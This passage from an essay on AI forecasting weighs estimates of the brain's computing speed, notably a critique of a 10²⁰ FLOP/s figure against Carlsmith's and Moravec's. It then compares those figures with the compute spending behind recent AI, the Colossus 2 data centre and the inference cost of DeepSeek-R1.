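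Their cost step looks so unlikely because they put the brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's preferred figure. At their own 2023 prices, a program that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would have cost $2.50 an hour to run, a tenth of their limit, while one that needed 10²¹ would have cost $2.5 million an hour. They allowed for an AI that needs much less computation than a brain by spreading their probability evenly over the ten powers of ten from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵, but most of that probability still fell on machines nobody could afford.

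They gave two reasons for the high figure. In a 2021 study, it took a network of about 1,000 artificial units to reproduce the behaviour of one real neuron, so they applied a factor of 1,000. They applied another factor of 100 because a neuron computes all the time, even when it does not fire. They wrote that counting only spikes is like estimating the size of a file "by counting the 1s".

The first argument is serious, and Carlsmith's widest range allows for it. The second looks weaker, because firing decisions are made per neuron, and there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. If 10¹¹ neurons each make 100 decisions a second, at 100 operations per decision, the total is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That might double Carlsmith's preferred estimate, but it wouldn't multiply it by 100 unless the program had to revisit every silent synapse at each decision.

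### How capable AI arrived

Moravec expected AI researchers to wait until brain-scale machines were cheap. Bostrom likewise thought they might get such machines up to a decade after the owners of the best supercomputers. Instead, AI companies built the world's largest computers and used them to train models that many people could share.

The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's figures for November 2026. That is about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at peak, more than 11,000 times what $3 million buys at Exxact's price. At half of peak, it would perform about 6.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days. The $3 million machine, also at half of peak, would take about 3,100 years to perform as many.

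Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this growth. The computing used to train leading language models has increased fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has increased 3.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending therefore accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth. Forecasters in the 2000s mostly held the budget fixed and waited for prices to fall, so the rise in spending was the change they were least able to predict with their formulas.

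Epoch AI's index of the best AI models' capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability had been gaining 6 points a year. No estimate of the brain's speed would have helped predict that date, because the faster progress came from a new way of training and using models.

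Once a company has trained a large model, it can run it on a single server. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Stored at 8 bits each, they fill about a third of the memory of a DGX B300, so a machine like the $413,000 Exxact server can hold the model and serve many people at once. Nvidia cites a cost of $0.24 per million tokens, with each user receiving 102 tokens a second. At that rate, an hour of continuous writing for one user costs about nine cents.

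The computation per user is also small. Producing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter in use. Even if R1 used all of them every time, which it doesn't, the total would be

2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 102 = 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s,

close to Moravec's figure for a brain and about a seventh of Carlsmith's. R1 can't do everything a person can, and developers have since released much stronger models, often without saying how large they are. It is still hard to square with the idea that useful reasoning needs 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The lower estimates fit better, although a language model that writes well on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s tells us little about what it would take to copy the brain of the person reading it.
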